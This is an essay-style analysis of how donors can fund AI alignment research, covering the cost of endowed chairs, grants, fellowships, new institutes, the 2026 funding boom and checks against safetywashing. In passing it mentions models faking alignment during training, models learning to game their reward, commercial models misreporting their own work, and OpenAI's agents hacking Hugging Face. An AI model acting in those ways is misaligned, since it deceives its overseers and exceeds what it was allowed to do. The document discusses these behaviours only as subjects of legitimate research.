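Other universities charge more. Harvard Medical School asks for $4 million, of which $400,000 goes to the school's general purposes (*Endowed Affiliate Professorships*). Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Law School Announces $31.4 Million Donation* (2026) reports a gift for six professorships, or about $5.2 million each. The University of Chicago has received $50 million towards a campaign to raise nearly $200 million, which it is starting in order to recruit, retain and support 20 scholars. Georgetown's chair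 is the most expensive of this group, at $13.7 million for a single post in AI research and teaching (Barone, *$13.7M gift establishes endowed Computer Science chair focused on artificial intelligence*, 2025).

| Post | Gift per post | Yearly income at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Professorship, Allen School | $1 million | $40,000 |
| Chair, Allen School | $3 million | $120,000 |
| Affiliate professorship, Harvard Medical School | $3.6 million after the deduction | $144,000 |
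| Professorship, Harvard Law School | $5.2 million | $209,000 |
| Scholar, University of Chicago campaign | About $10 million | $400,000 |
| Chair, Georgetown | $13.7 million | $548,000 |

The last two incomes are upper limits, because the universities may spend part of the money directly instead of investing it. The money for Toronto's Hinton Chair is partly for an endowment and partly for research. Google gave $10 million and the university matched it, in Canadian dollars according to BetaKit's *University of Toronto establishes AI research chair*.

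These gifts are for AI in general. Perez reports that Chicago's scholars will use AI in their own disciplines, from the arts to medicine, law and economics. The campaign could therefore reach its target without adding any alignment researchers.

### The cost of a working group

A useful alignment group might consist of one professor, four PhD students and enough computing power for their work. UC San Diego's *Assistant Professor (tenure track)* gives a salary range of $146,000 to $265,000 for people in AI and machine learning. A salary of $200,000 is therefore a reasonable estimate, and benefits might add 30%. Renting eight chips all year at $2.50 an hour each costs about $175,000.

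| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Professor's salary and benefits | $260,000 |
| Four PhD students | $400,000 |
| Eight chips, running all year | $175,000 |
| Travel and equipment | $25,000 |
| Total | $860,000 |

To pay for all this permanently at 4% a year, a donor would have to give:

$860,000 ÷ 0.04 = $21.5 million

If the university pays the professor, as it normally does, the remaining costs are $600,000 a year, which would require an endowment of $15 million. Georgetown's gift would nearly cover that, while an Allen School chair would cover a fifth. If all five people used AI at the rate of the median OpenAI researcher, the computing bill would be $750,000 and the whole group would need an endowment of about $36 million.

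Computing power may come from another source. *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that the company will provide $50 million of computing a year for five years. At $175,000 per group, each year's computing would supply about 285 groups, many more than Britain has. For those five years, an alignment professor there may find chips easier to get than students, and a donor could plan the gift accordingly.

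#### Endowment or ten years of funding

A donor with $21.5 million could instead pay for groups directly and spend all the money within ten years. If the unspent part earns 4% a year after inflation, then funding one group for ten years takes:

$860,000 × (1 − 1.04^−10) ÷ 0.04 ≈ $7.0 million

So the same gift could support one group forever or three groups for ten years. The endowed group would need 30 years to do as much work as the three groups would do in ten. About 68% of an endowment's value lies in what it pays for after the first decade. That suits a professorship of Greek, but it's a poor bargain for a donor who thinks most of the important work on alignment has to happen by 2037.

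*Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* records that the Berkeley centre of that name, which opened in 2016, had received over $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy by June 2022. That is nearly $3 million a year over six years. As an endowment, the same sum would have yielded $684,000 a year, less than a quarter as much.

But a university that gives someone tenure may have to pay that person for 30 years, so it won't create a permanent post in return for ten years of direct funding unless it is willing to take over the salary. York's first lectureship suggests some universities are willing. The new lecturer spends three years as a research fellow with the foundation's support before taking up the lectureship in 2028. The University of York (2025) advertised the job as permanent, at £45,413 to £55,755 a year. Three years' salary is £136,000 to £167,000, before pension and other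 costs. If the university pays from 2028 on, a gift of that size has created a permanent academic job, or brought one forward, for a small fraction of what a chair costs.

For a donor who wants to act quickly, the best offer is probably to pay the group's running costs for ten years, at about $4.9 million, if the university promises to create a new post and pay its salary throughout. A refusal may indicate that the department doesn't much want an alignment professor.

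### Chairs that add nobody

A university can spend the money exactly as the agreement requires without changing the number of alignment researchers. The simplest way is to give the chair to someone it already employs. The University of Oxford's *Oxford establishes Ashall Professorship in Artificial Intelligence following Ashall donation* (2024) announced that the first holder would be Michael Wooldridge, from its own computer science department. Washington's new chair went to Noah Smith, who was already its Amazon Professor of Machine Learning. According to the University of Toronto's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute*, Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud were already associate professors there when they were made Schwartz Reisman Chairs.

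Other chairs go to professors from other universities. The Saint's *University Appoints AI Chair Following £3 Million Donation* reports that St Andrews recruited Lars Kotthoff from the University of Wyoming, where he already held a named chair. The University of Edinburgh's *Ethics of data and AI are focus of key appointment* describes Shannon Vallor's similar move from Santa Clara University. These moves don't increase the number of professors in a subject unless the old university hires a replacement in it.

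Appointing an existing professor to the chair may still keep someone who would otherwise have left, or let a professor who works mainly on robustness fund alignment students. A donor who wants the chair to add a new professor has to write that into the agreement, for example by requiring the department to search outside for an assistant professor and to create the post in addition to those it already planned. Harvey Mudd expects to hire an assistant professor for its chair, so it may well add one.

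#### Too few candidates

The thirteen professor-led groups in McAleese's table might produce about 20 PhDs a year. If a fifth of those graduates stay in academia, as AI PhDs in general did in 2022, that gives four possible candidates for professorships. The real number is higher, because many other professors now supervise safety work and some researchers at labs and nonprofits would consider a university job. But if universities created ten alignment chairs in one year, they would probably fill most of them with people from existing alignment groups.

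Alignment also has to compete with the rest of computer science for faculty. *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches* (Wills, 2023) counted 423 institutions trying to fill 865 tenure-track posts for 2024. WashU alone plans to recruit more than 30 people over three years through its *AI Faculty Cluster Hire*.

Harvard faces the same question of supply in its recent attempt to raise money for professors with a wider range of political views. Minding the Campus' *Harvard’s $10 Million Viewpoint Diversity Fix Won’t Work* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that Harvard will find hardly anyone to hire, because too few suitable people hold junior posts elsewhere. It recommends that donors first endow 20 professorships at less prestigious universities. The advice about what to fund first also applies to alignment, whatever one thinks of the article's politics.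 Two or three junior posts a year for five years would draw on five years of graduates and cost less than a few prestigious chairs.

#### A change of subject

Tenure protects professors' freedom to choose what they study, so nobody can make a professor hired to work on alignment stay in the field. She might leave because she has lost faith in her methods, which is a good reason, or because it is easier to publish on another subject. A donor can reduce the risk of the second without touching her job. The agreement could guarantee her salary whatever she works on, but restrict the money for students and computing to alignment projects, with a review every five years by researchers from other universities.

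#### The donor's influence

A donor may reasonably choose a chair's subject, but choosing its holder is more contentious. A reader of *How can we secure more research positions* warned that academics often regard a large outside role in hiring as a breach of good practice, and mentioned the controversies over posts funded by the Charles Koch Foundation. The reader also thought that a school might divert such posts to its own research interests, and suggested that sympathetic professors inside the school lead the hiring. The author partly agreed, and accepted that the new researchers should have no say in their departments' later appointments.

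Faculty resistance to donor-funded professorships formed quickly at Harvard. The UCLA Faculty Association's *Will Harvard Continue to Lead the Charge?* (2026) reproduces a report that the university was quietly asking donors for $10 million per professorship in its campaign for "viewpoint diversity". The College Fix's *Majority of faculty oppose Harvard plan to hire professors* later reported that most faculty surveyed opposed the plan. Alignment is less divisive than party politics, but a department is still unlikely to send its best students to a colleague it feels a donor has imposed on it.

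An endowment protects a professor's independence better than yearly gifts do. Once an AI company has paid for a chair, it cannot take the money back if the holder publishes an embarrassing result about its model.

#### Departure to industry

Grosse and Duvenaud were both working at Anthropic when Toronto gave them their chairs, so a chair doesn't keep its holder away from the labs, which can offer far more money. But the endowment outlasts the holder. When David Notkin, who held the Allen School's Bradley Chair, died in 2013, the school had a successor in place a year later. A long leave is harder to deal with than a resignation, but the agreement could redirect the chair's income after a year's leave to a temporary replacement or to the holder's students.

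### Whether the students would finish too late

A professorship that takes two years to fill produces its first PhDs after about seven years. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, six months before the professor in the timetable above would start. If people can no longer contribute much to alignment after March 2028, the professorship will achieve little.

Part of the answer is that students do research long before they graduate. Suppose that the professor starts two years after the gift and spends half the week on research, that two students start at the same time and two more a year later, and that new students replace those who finish. The group then does this much work:

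| Years since the gift | Professor (researcher-years) | Students (researcher-years) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 18 | 20.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 30 | 34 |

By the time the first student graduates, the group has done about 20 researcher-years of work. The table counts a beginner's year as a full one and includes students who would have worked on alignment anyway, so the chair really adds less than that. Even so, a chair starts to be useful after closer to three or four years than seven.

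Nobody knows the deadline, either. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 50% chance that human alignment research stops mattering within two years of the gift, a 25% chance that it stops after seven, and a 25% chance that it lasts at least ten. Over the first ten years, the expected amount of useful work is:

0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 20.5 + 0.25 × 34 ≈ 13.6 researcher-years

That is 40% of what the group would do if the donor were sure of having ten years. A donor who thinks time is short should therefore discount a new professorship heavily, but not to zero. Also, automated researchers would probably still need people to direct them.

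The objection weakens the case for a permanent endowment much more than the case for a new post, because most of an endowment's value comes more than ten years from now. It is also a reason to prefer grants to existing professors, who can start within months.

Universities have ways to fill a chair faster. *New professorship to fuel research at the intersection of finance and AI* (Cropp, 2026) describes a donor to Penn State who promised $3 million from his estate and added $250,000 over five years so that the professorship could begin at once. The university gave it to an associate professor it already employed. Most of the quick routes have the drawback of favoring existing faculty, because they can start soonest. A donor who wants both speed and new people could pay for two or three postdoctoral researchers in an existing alignment group during the search for a professor. They could start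 within a year, and one of them might be a strong candidate by the time the department interviews for the chair.

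## Choosing among grants, fellowships and new institutes

A donor who doesn't want to wait two years for a new professor has quicker options. Grants let existing groups take on more people within months. Fellowships bring in newcomers for a few weeks or months at a time, and a new institute can hire experienced researchers away from other jobs. All of these can pay for work that would have happened anyway.

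### Grants to researchers already in post

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas. Applicants began with a 300-word submission and could expect a reply within two weeks and a decision in about two months. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million. They could pay for access to commercial models, salaries on a project of up to two years, or a new professor's start-up package. The funder encouraged people to apply for a start-up package even if they might go into industry instead.

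The call favored work on current models. Open Philanthropy marked eight areas as favorites, including experiments on models that pretend to be aligned during training. It warned applicants that it would set a high bar for three others, including new approaches to aligning superintelligence. It admitted that the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew well. A professor who moved into safety because of this call would therefore probably count under the alignment rule but not the superintelligence rule.

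Demand for the money seems to have been strong. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* puts the funder's technical safety grants for 2025 at more than $150 million, nearly four times the call's budget, though some of that presumably went to projects outside the call. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of the money, lists $1.1 million from the call for Redwood Research to work with outside researchers. Granted AI, a grant-search company, reproduces a university's notice that Huan Sun, an associate professor of computer science, won two grants. Awards like these don't show how many recipients were new to safety research.

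For a professor with a group, a grant mostly buys students' time. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave Stanford $1,337,600 over four years for safety research by Percy Liang and three graduate students:

$1,337,600 ÷ (4 × 3) ≈ $111,000 per student-year

Recent grants are similar in size. According to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025), the professors' team received $412,500 over two years, or about $206,000 a year, which would cover two PhD students at American prices.

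The cost per *added* researcher-year is higher, because some of the students would have worked on alignment anyway. One of Liang's students in 2017 was Jacob Steinhardt, whose group at Berkeley has nine full-time equivalents in McAleese's table. He had already co-written a well-known paper on AI safety problems in 2016, so he might have worked on alignment without the grant. If half of a grant's students would have entered the field without it, $111,000 per student-year becomes $222,000 per added researcher-year.

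A grant can fail because it pays for work applicants already planned to do, described in the funder's terms. To check for this, a funder can ask applicants what they will do if rejected, then look at what the rejected ones actually did. This is cheap, and the next donor would learn a good deal from the results.

Funders also have trouble finding enough good proposals and enough people to read them. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held the work back. But when his team looked for opportunities they had missed, they were somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. One response is to have another organization choose the grantees. The nonprofit FAR.AI has $12 million from Open Philanthropy to pass on to academics and independent researchers. According to its *Grantmaking*, FAR.AI considers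 only people nominated by trusted experts because it can't evaluate open applications yet. Its grantees include Florian Tramèr, whose group was missing from McAleese's table. Nominations save time, but they are unlikely to reach a professor whom nobody in the field has met.

#### Foundations and governments

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, ran a call for proposals in 2026 that came closer to the core of alignment. Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* lists three aims: studying why safety training still leaves models with goals that fail under pressure, developing better measurements and ways to control what models learn, and overseeing systems whose answers people cannot check. Grants were either up to $1 million or from $1 million to more than $5 million, and lasted one to three years.

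Schmidt Sciences preferred joint proposals from several principal investigators and was most interested in the larger grants. That favors established professors who already know others in the field over someone like Ruth in her first year. A three-year grant is also shorter than an American PhD, so a professor who relies on one to admit a student has to find money elsewhere for the last two or three years.

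The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team has run a fund of about £30 million called the Alignment Project. The fund shows that a government can attract private money to a programme it controls. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a $7.5 million contribution, nearly a fifth of the fund at recent exchange rates. Professors who take the money deal with a public body instead of a company. But the fund depended on a small staff of specialists, several of whom left in 2026 to start a nonprofit.

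The US National Science Foundation (NSF) also started a safety programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, in 2023, with about $20 million and support from Open Philanthropy. Its call for proposals set deadlines only in 2023 and 2024. An American professor who wants federal money for alignment now probably has to apply to a general programme such as CAREER, the NSF's award for junior faculty, which lasts five years, long enough to see a student through a PhD. Granted AI's *The AI Alignment Funding Boom* suggests combining a CAREER award with smaller grants for particular experiments. It also mentions Tech Labs, a new NSF scheme that will give teams $10 million to $50 million a year and might cover AI safety. Granted AI has a commercial interest in making funding look plentiful, so an applicant should check with the NSF before planning around either option.

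#### Computing power and access to models

Grants of computing power can make existing researchers more productive within weeks, though they don't add new ones. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits on Tinker, the company's service for retraining open-weight models. The maximum is twice what Microsoft gave the NYU group. Suggested projects include finding out when retraining a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave more widely, and whether early signs can predict that a model will learn to game its reward. Both are alignment projects that need a model whose parameters the researcher can change.

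Credits can't be used to pay a student, though, and they tie a project to the models one company supports. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers money, office space and computing at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. It gives priority to people who will work there in person, so it suits independent researchers better than professors. None of these schemes gives access to the labs' unreleased models, and a donor with $50 million can't buy that access.

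### Fellowships

MATS, the best-known fellowship programme, has tracks such as empirical research, theory and policy. Applicants choose tracks, then apply to "streams", each of which follows the research agenda of one or more mentors. In summer 2024, about 90 fellows did ten weeks of research in Berkeley with 40 mentors, according to *Satvik Golechha*, MATS's profile of a former fellow. Fellows can apply for an extension, and about 80% of those who applied in recent rounds got one.

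Per week of research, fellows cost about as much as PhD students. Pivotal, a nine-week programme in London, pays a stipend of up to £8,000, with £2,000 for accommodation and at least £2,500 for computing. Over a full year, that would come to:

£12,500 × 52 ÷ 9 ≈ £72,000

Staff, offices and mentors' time might raise this to about £110,000 (roughly $150,000). The research starts within months of the donation, but there is little of it. MATS's 90 fellows together did about 17 researcher-years of work in that summer's ten weeks. Nearly all of a fellowship's value therefore depends on what the fellows do afterwards.

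#### Applicants, supervisors or jobs

AI safety fellowships will produce an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. That is more than two for every full-time technical safety researcher now in the field, yet many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. It is tempting to conclude that tens of thousands of people are trying to enter. An acceptance rate of 3% for all 2,250 places (the middle of the range) would imply:

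2,250 ÷ 0.03 = 75,000 applications

But people apply to many programmes. If each sent ten applications, there would be 7,500 applicants, and 30% of them would get in somewhere. Competition would still be severe, but similar to that for a place at a good university. Either way, the field isn't short of junior people who want to join it.

Jobs are scarcer than fellowships. A field of 1,000 people that grows by 30% a year has about 300 new jobs to offer, plus a few that people leave. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. If 80% of this year's 2,250 fellows did the same, 1,800 people would enter the field in one year and nearly triple it. No headcount shows growth like that. Some of the fellows work on policy, many are part-time, and some people do two or three fellowships in a row, so the number looking for their first technical job must be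 well below 2,250, though it probably still exceeds the number of jobs.

The shortage of jobs is partly a shortage of supervisors. Organisations that could afford another junior researcher often have nobody free to direct one, so they hire only people who can already work alone. The same shortage limits the fellowships. At MATS's 2024 ratio of 90 fellows to 40 mentors, the year's fellows would need:

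2,250 ÷ (90 ÷ 40) = 1,000 mentors

That is the size of the whole technical field. Programmes manage because some mentors take several groups a year and others give their fellows only an hour or two a week. AI agents may make the mismatch worse, since they are already good at the well-defined tasks that supervisors used to give beginners.

Another general fellowship would therefore add fewer researchers than it graduates, because it would compete for the same mentors and send more people after the same jobs. Money would go further on research managers, who supervise juniors day to day and needn't be brilliant researchers themselves, or on year-long fellowships for people who have already led research in another field. For example, a statistician with ten years' experience might need a year to learn the open problems, but could then supervise others. The same argument favors new professorships,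 although they are slow.

Mentors also decide what newcomers work on. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, 2 December 2026) collects the projects and mentor streams that MATS, Pivotal, SPAR and AI Safety Camp had advertised, and labels each with its research themes. Garg describes each project as a senior researcher's bet on what is worth doing. Fellows can choose among these projects but can seldom add their own. If most mentors work on interpretability, most fellows will learn interpretability, even if another subject needs people more. Funders could use Garg's method to find subjects with few mentors and pay someone to supervise work on them. They would need to weight projects by the number of fellows on each, because a stream with six fellows would otherwise count the same as a project with one.

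### An institute on the scale of a national project

Some people think grants and fellowships are much too small for the problem. *Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment* proposes an institute with hundreds to thousands of researchers and engineers, and as much computing power as the leading AI companies have. It would offer top capabilities researchers competitive pay and freedom to choose their work, which would strengthen alignment and weaken the AI race. Students would get stipends and mentors on terms as good as a PhD or a first job in industry. The plan also covers housing, healthcare and a location safe from global catastrophes.

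Paying a thousand people $500,000 each would cost $500 million a year, which the largest donors could afford. But they couldn't also pay for computing power on the scale of a leading company. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX alone costs $15 billion a year, thirty times as much as the salaries, so only a government or an AI company could pay for the institute as described.

Hiring capabilities researchers away would do little to slow the labs. Suppose that the institute hires 100 of the roughly 3,700 capabilities researchers at the four largest labs (a guess from earlier figures), and that each lab's replacements are 80% as good. The labs then lose the equivalent of:

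100 × (1 − 0.8) = 20 researchers

That is about 0.5% of the total, so the case for hiring them has to rest on what they would do for alignment. Some would be excellent, because they know how frontier models behave and can run large experiments. Others would come for the money, and an institute that matches the labs' best offers might pay several million dollars a year for someone who needs a year to learn the subject. Those offers would also raise the cost of hiring everyone else, including the academics and nonprofit staff already working on alignment.

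The name also drew an objection. Someone who had pitched a similar idea reported hearing that the Manhattan Project was a poor model because people associate it with offensive weapons. The comparison is also misleading because physicists already understood fission and knew roughly what they had to build when the Manhattan Project began, whereas alignment researchers still disagree about where to start. The director of an institute with a thousand staff might therefore commit most of them to the wrong approach, while twenty smaller groups would be less likely to all make the same mistake.

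#### Resolution and other new institutes

The closest thing to such an institute so far is Resolution, Geoffrey Irving's nonprofit, which Nguyen and Barnett short-listed under its earlier name, Sequent. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) calls the $160 million grant to Resolution its largest ever for AI safety. Resolution announced the grant in July, a month after its founding, and the amount is about four times what Elon Musk gave the nonprofit OpenAI (Pirate Wires, 2026). According to NeuronFeed, a news site, $52 million of the grant depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs. If so, Coefficient Giving has some protection against Resolution failing to find enough good people, which is the most likely way for it to fail.

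At $500,000 per researcher-year, $160 million would fund 320 researcher-years. The true figure will be lower because Resolution wants to automate part of its theoretical work and will spend heavily on computing. But McAleese's table listed only 12 full-time equivalents in agent foundations and similar theory, so one grant could multiply the number of people working on methods meant to still work on very capable systems.

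Resolution's first researchers, however, already worked on alignment, mainly on the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and at Timaeus, a small nonprofit that studies the mathematics of learning. One of them, Daniel Murfet, had earlier given up a tenured university post to work on alignment. The group may achieve more together and with better computers, but hiring them added nobody to the field. Whether the field grows depends on whom Resolution hires next and whether the researchers' old employers replace them.

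Coefficient Giving has approved an initial $10 million for the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up another new institute, which encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Such mathematicians already have secure jobs and strong students, and few would have worked on alignment otherwise. The risk is that they pick problems for their elegance. The grant took 12 days from the first conversation to approval, which shows that funders can approve large grants quickly.

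### The money available in late 2026

Money was scarce for most of the field's history but no longer is. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Grants to established nonprofits have also grown. Redwood Research will get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI will get $68 million over three.

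A billion dollars is twice the $500 million a year that, on a generous estimate, it would take to employ all 1,000 technical safety researchers. The figures aren't directly comparable, because many of the commitments cover several years and some pay for security or training. But they suggest that good alignment projects in 2026 seldom fail because donors have too little money. Coefficient Giving describes staff time as the main limit on its work, and says there are more promising projects than people to carry them out. Perhaps 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide handle AI safety money, which is one reason MATS now trains fellows to investigate grants.

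In September Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of ambitious AI safety projects. The funder is particularly interested in staff at frontier AI companies and thinks many of them could achieve more by starting something of their own. The scheme could add people to the field if capabilities researchers leave to found alignment groups, but if the founders come from a lab's safety team, the gain is mainly in independence. New organisations also need managers, and the field has few experienced ones.

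More money may come from AI company shares. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection covers all causes and assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would list on the stock market. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $2 trillion and had more than 2,500 employees. The company has since gone public. Its founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and many early employees come from a movement that takes giving seriously. If 1% of the projected $40 billion went to technical alignment research, that $400 million a year could fund 800 people at $500,000 each.

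Employees usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell their shares, and new donors take time to choose causes, so most of this money would arrive in 2027 or later. Donors who already have cash therefore have a reason to give early, because organisations that hire and train people now will be able to use the later money well. Donors who wait will be competing to fund the same few groups.

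### Money that depends on AI companies' success

Much of this money gains value when AI companies do well, and some of it pays for research that could embarrass them. For example, after OpenAI's agents hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside investigators. Redwood's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. Nothing suggests that this affected the investigation, but Stan makes a strong case that independent scrutiny of frontier AI has come to depend on the stock-market value of frontier AI companies.

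One danger is that the money disappears. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the frontier labs are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One respondent cited an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Suppose that a foundation holds $100 million in AI shares and promises a university $20 million a year for five years. If the shares fall by 80% after the first payment, the foundation has $16 million left, and the university receives only $36 million of the promised $100 million. Students who started because of the promise lose their funding in the second year. The field lost funding in a similar way in 2022, when the crypto exchange FTX collapsed and its charitable fund stopped paying the grants it had promised.

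Another respondent suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI progress had stalled. The work may be less urgent in that case, but that wouldn't help a PhD student whose funding disappeared. The respondent also assumes that share prices fall because AI is less capable than expected. They could equally fall because cheap competitors had taken the leading labs' customers, and then alignment research would be as necessary as before.

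Having several funders protects an organization less than it seems to. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the nonprofit's main supporters. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gets its money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic. Chen suspects that both Tallinn and Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient Giving, have a large share of their wealth in AI, so a fall in AI valuations could force two of the three funders to cut back at the same time.

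The conflict can also affect which research gets money, even if everyone acts in good faith. People who made their fortunes at Anthropic tend to believe that alignment is solvable and that solving it requires work on frontier models, since that belief is why many of them joined. They will find a proposal to improve training methods more convincing than one that aims to show that no current method can work, or that companies should stop. Applicants notice this and write proposals they expect to be funded.

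Donors who own shares in AI companies have a conflict of interest, but it is fairly mild for most alignment research because the companies want aligned models too. It is strongest when a result could delay a product, such as when a professor tests whether a commercial model misreports its work. Anthropic has reportedly begun asking job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. A university could ask donors the same question. If the loss would ruin a donor, the university should ask for the whole gift in advance and in cash. Donors can remove most of the remaining conflict by selling their shares before pledging money and letting people with no stake in AI choose the projects.

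### Dividing $50 million

Suppose a donor has $50 million in cash and wants to add as much alignment research as possible. The best way to divide the money among grants, fellowships and new institutes depends mainly on how long the donor thinks human research will matter. The table gives one plan for a donor who counts only the next three years and another for one who counts the next ten. Researcher-years are in brackets.

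| Use | First work after | Cost per researcher-year | Three-year plan | Ten-year plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More students, postdocs and engineers in existing groups | Months | $200,000 | $20 million (100) | $15 million (75) |
| Experienced staff at nonprofits and institutes | Months | $500,000 | $15 million (30) | $5 million (10) |
| Year-long fellowships for established researchers from other fields | Under a year | $250,000 | $5 million (20) | $5 million (20) |
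| Running costs of four new professors' groups | Two years | About $143,000 | None | $19.5 million (136) |
| Extra computing power | Weeks | Adds nobody | $8 million | $3 million |
| Choosing and checking the grants | At once | Adds nobody | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| Total | | | $50 million (150) | $50 million (241) |

The first three costs are round figures based on the examples above and include some computing. The new groups follow the ten-year offer proposed for professorships, which costs the donor about $4.9 million per group and yields 34 researcher-years. Neither plan includes a general fellowship for beginners, because others already pay for more beginners than the field can supervise or hire.

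The three-year plan spends more on computing because it leaves no time to train people. Its $8 million computing budget comes to about $53,000 per researcher per year, roughly a third of what the median OpenAI researcher uses. It also pays for more experienced staff, who can start on a hard problem straight away.

If the ten-year donor turns out to have only three years, the plan delivers much less. Assume that the $15 million for existing groups is spread evenly over five years, and that the nonprofit staff and the fellows do their work in the first three. The existing groups then contribute 45 researcher-years, the nonprofits 10 and the fellows 20. The four new groups have been running for only a year and contribute 10, for a total of 85. The three-year plan gives 150 in either case. If *p* is the probability that only the first three years count, the plans are equally good when:

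150 = 85p + 241(1 − p)

p = 91 ÷ 156 ≈ 0.58

So a donor should prefer the three-year plan only if short timelines are more likely than not by some margin. The break-even probability changes if some of the work would have happened anyway. If half of the people added to existing groups would have worked on alignment without the grant, while the four professorships bring new people into the field, the three-year plan falls to 100 researcher-years. The ten-year plan falls to 62.5 in three years or 203.5 in ten, and the break-even probability rises to about 73%. If the universities instead fill the new posts with people already in alignment, the break-even probability falls.

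These sums count a first-year student the same as an experienced researcher, which overstates the value of the ten-year plan. They also understate it by leaving out everything after the tenth year, when the four professors would still be training students.

Fifty million dollars is also only about a twentieth of what Coefficient Giving will commit this year. A donor of that size adds little by joining a large grant that would go ahead anyway. The money does more for projects that the big funders are too busy to find, such as the work of a professor with two alignment students and no contacts in the field. It also does more for projects whose results might be unwelcome to donors with AI shares, such as Ruth's tests of whether commercial models' reports about their own work are true.

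## Checking whether the field has grown in a way that matters

Three years after the donor spends the $50 million, the field could have more researchers and papers but be no closer to solving alignment. Some of the papers may describe the same work as before under a new label, and others may mainly help companies build more capable models. Many of the new researchers might have joined without the donor's help. An evaluator can test for each of these problems, but the tests work best if planned before the money is spent.

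### Old work with a new label

Researchers have incentives to relabel old work as safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) points out that people tend to treat anything from a famous safety researcher as safety work, that companies want to look responsible, and that academics want grants. A large new grant programme strengthens the incentive for academics. A professor who has studied image classifiers for ten years can add a paragraph about advanced AI to the introduction of their next paper and apply for a grant.

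To check whether a group is doing more alignment research or only relabelling its work, an evaluator could take ten papers the group published before its grant and ten from afterwards. The evaluator removes the titles, introductions, names and dates, then asks two outside researchers which papers fit a definition of alignment research written in advance. Suppose the group's professor called two of the earlier papers and eight of the later ones alignment research, while the outside researchers counted five of the earlier ones and six of the later ones. The group's output rose by six papers according to the professor but by only one according to the researchers, who counted three more of the earlier papers as alignment research and two fewer of the later ones.

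At half an hour per paper, the two readers would need 20 hours in total. They could sometimes guess a paper's date from the models it uses, so the test would not be perfectly blind.

### Work that mainly makes models more capable

A paper can be about alignment and still do more for capabilities. Ren and colleagues looked for signs of this in safety benchmarks, by checking whether models that were better at everything also got better safety scores. They took 26 chat models and gave each a capability score, a weighted sum of its results on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense:

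capability score = w₁ × test 1 + w₂ × test 2 + … + w₁₂ × test 12

They chose the weights with principal component analysis, which finds the combination of tests on which the models differ most. The resulting capability score captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relationship, and −100% means the reverse order. Every safety benchmark is scored so that a higher number means a safer model.

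| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Scalable oversight, using questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting attacks written by people | −31.4% |
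| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlates with them about as strongly is hard to distinguish from another capability test. Ren and colleagues found high correlations for around half of the safety benchmarks. A company could train a bigger model, score higher on those benchmarks, and advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

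The choice of measure can matter as much as the subject. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common measure of this, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy in chat models, while another, root mean square calibration error, had one of only 20.1%. The Brier score combines two things:

Brier score = (calibration error)² + refinement term

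The refinement term is small when a model is highly accurate, so a more accurate model can get a better Brier score without estimating its uncertainty any better.

These results are a better reason to fund work on problems that greater capability won't fix than to dismiss whole subjects. Researchers on scalable oversight often use hard questions to test whether a weaker judge can get true answers from a stronger model. The stronger model's own score on those questions is weak evidence of whether the oversight method works.

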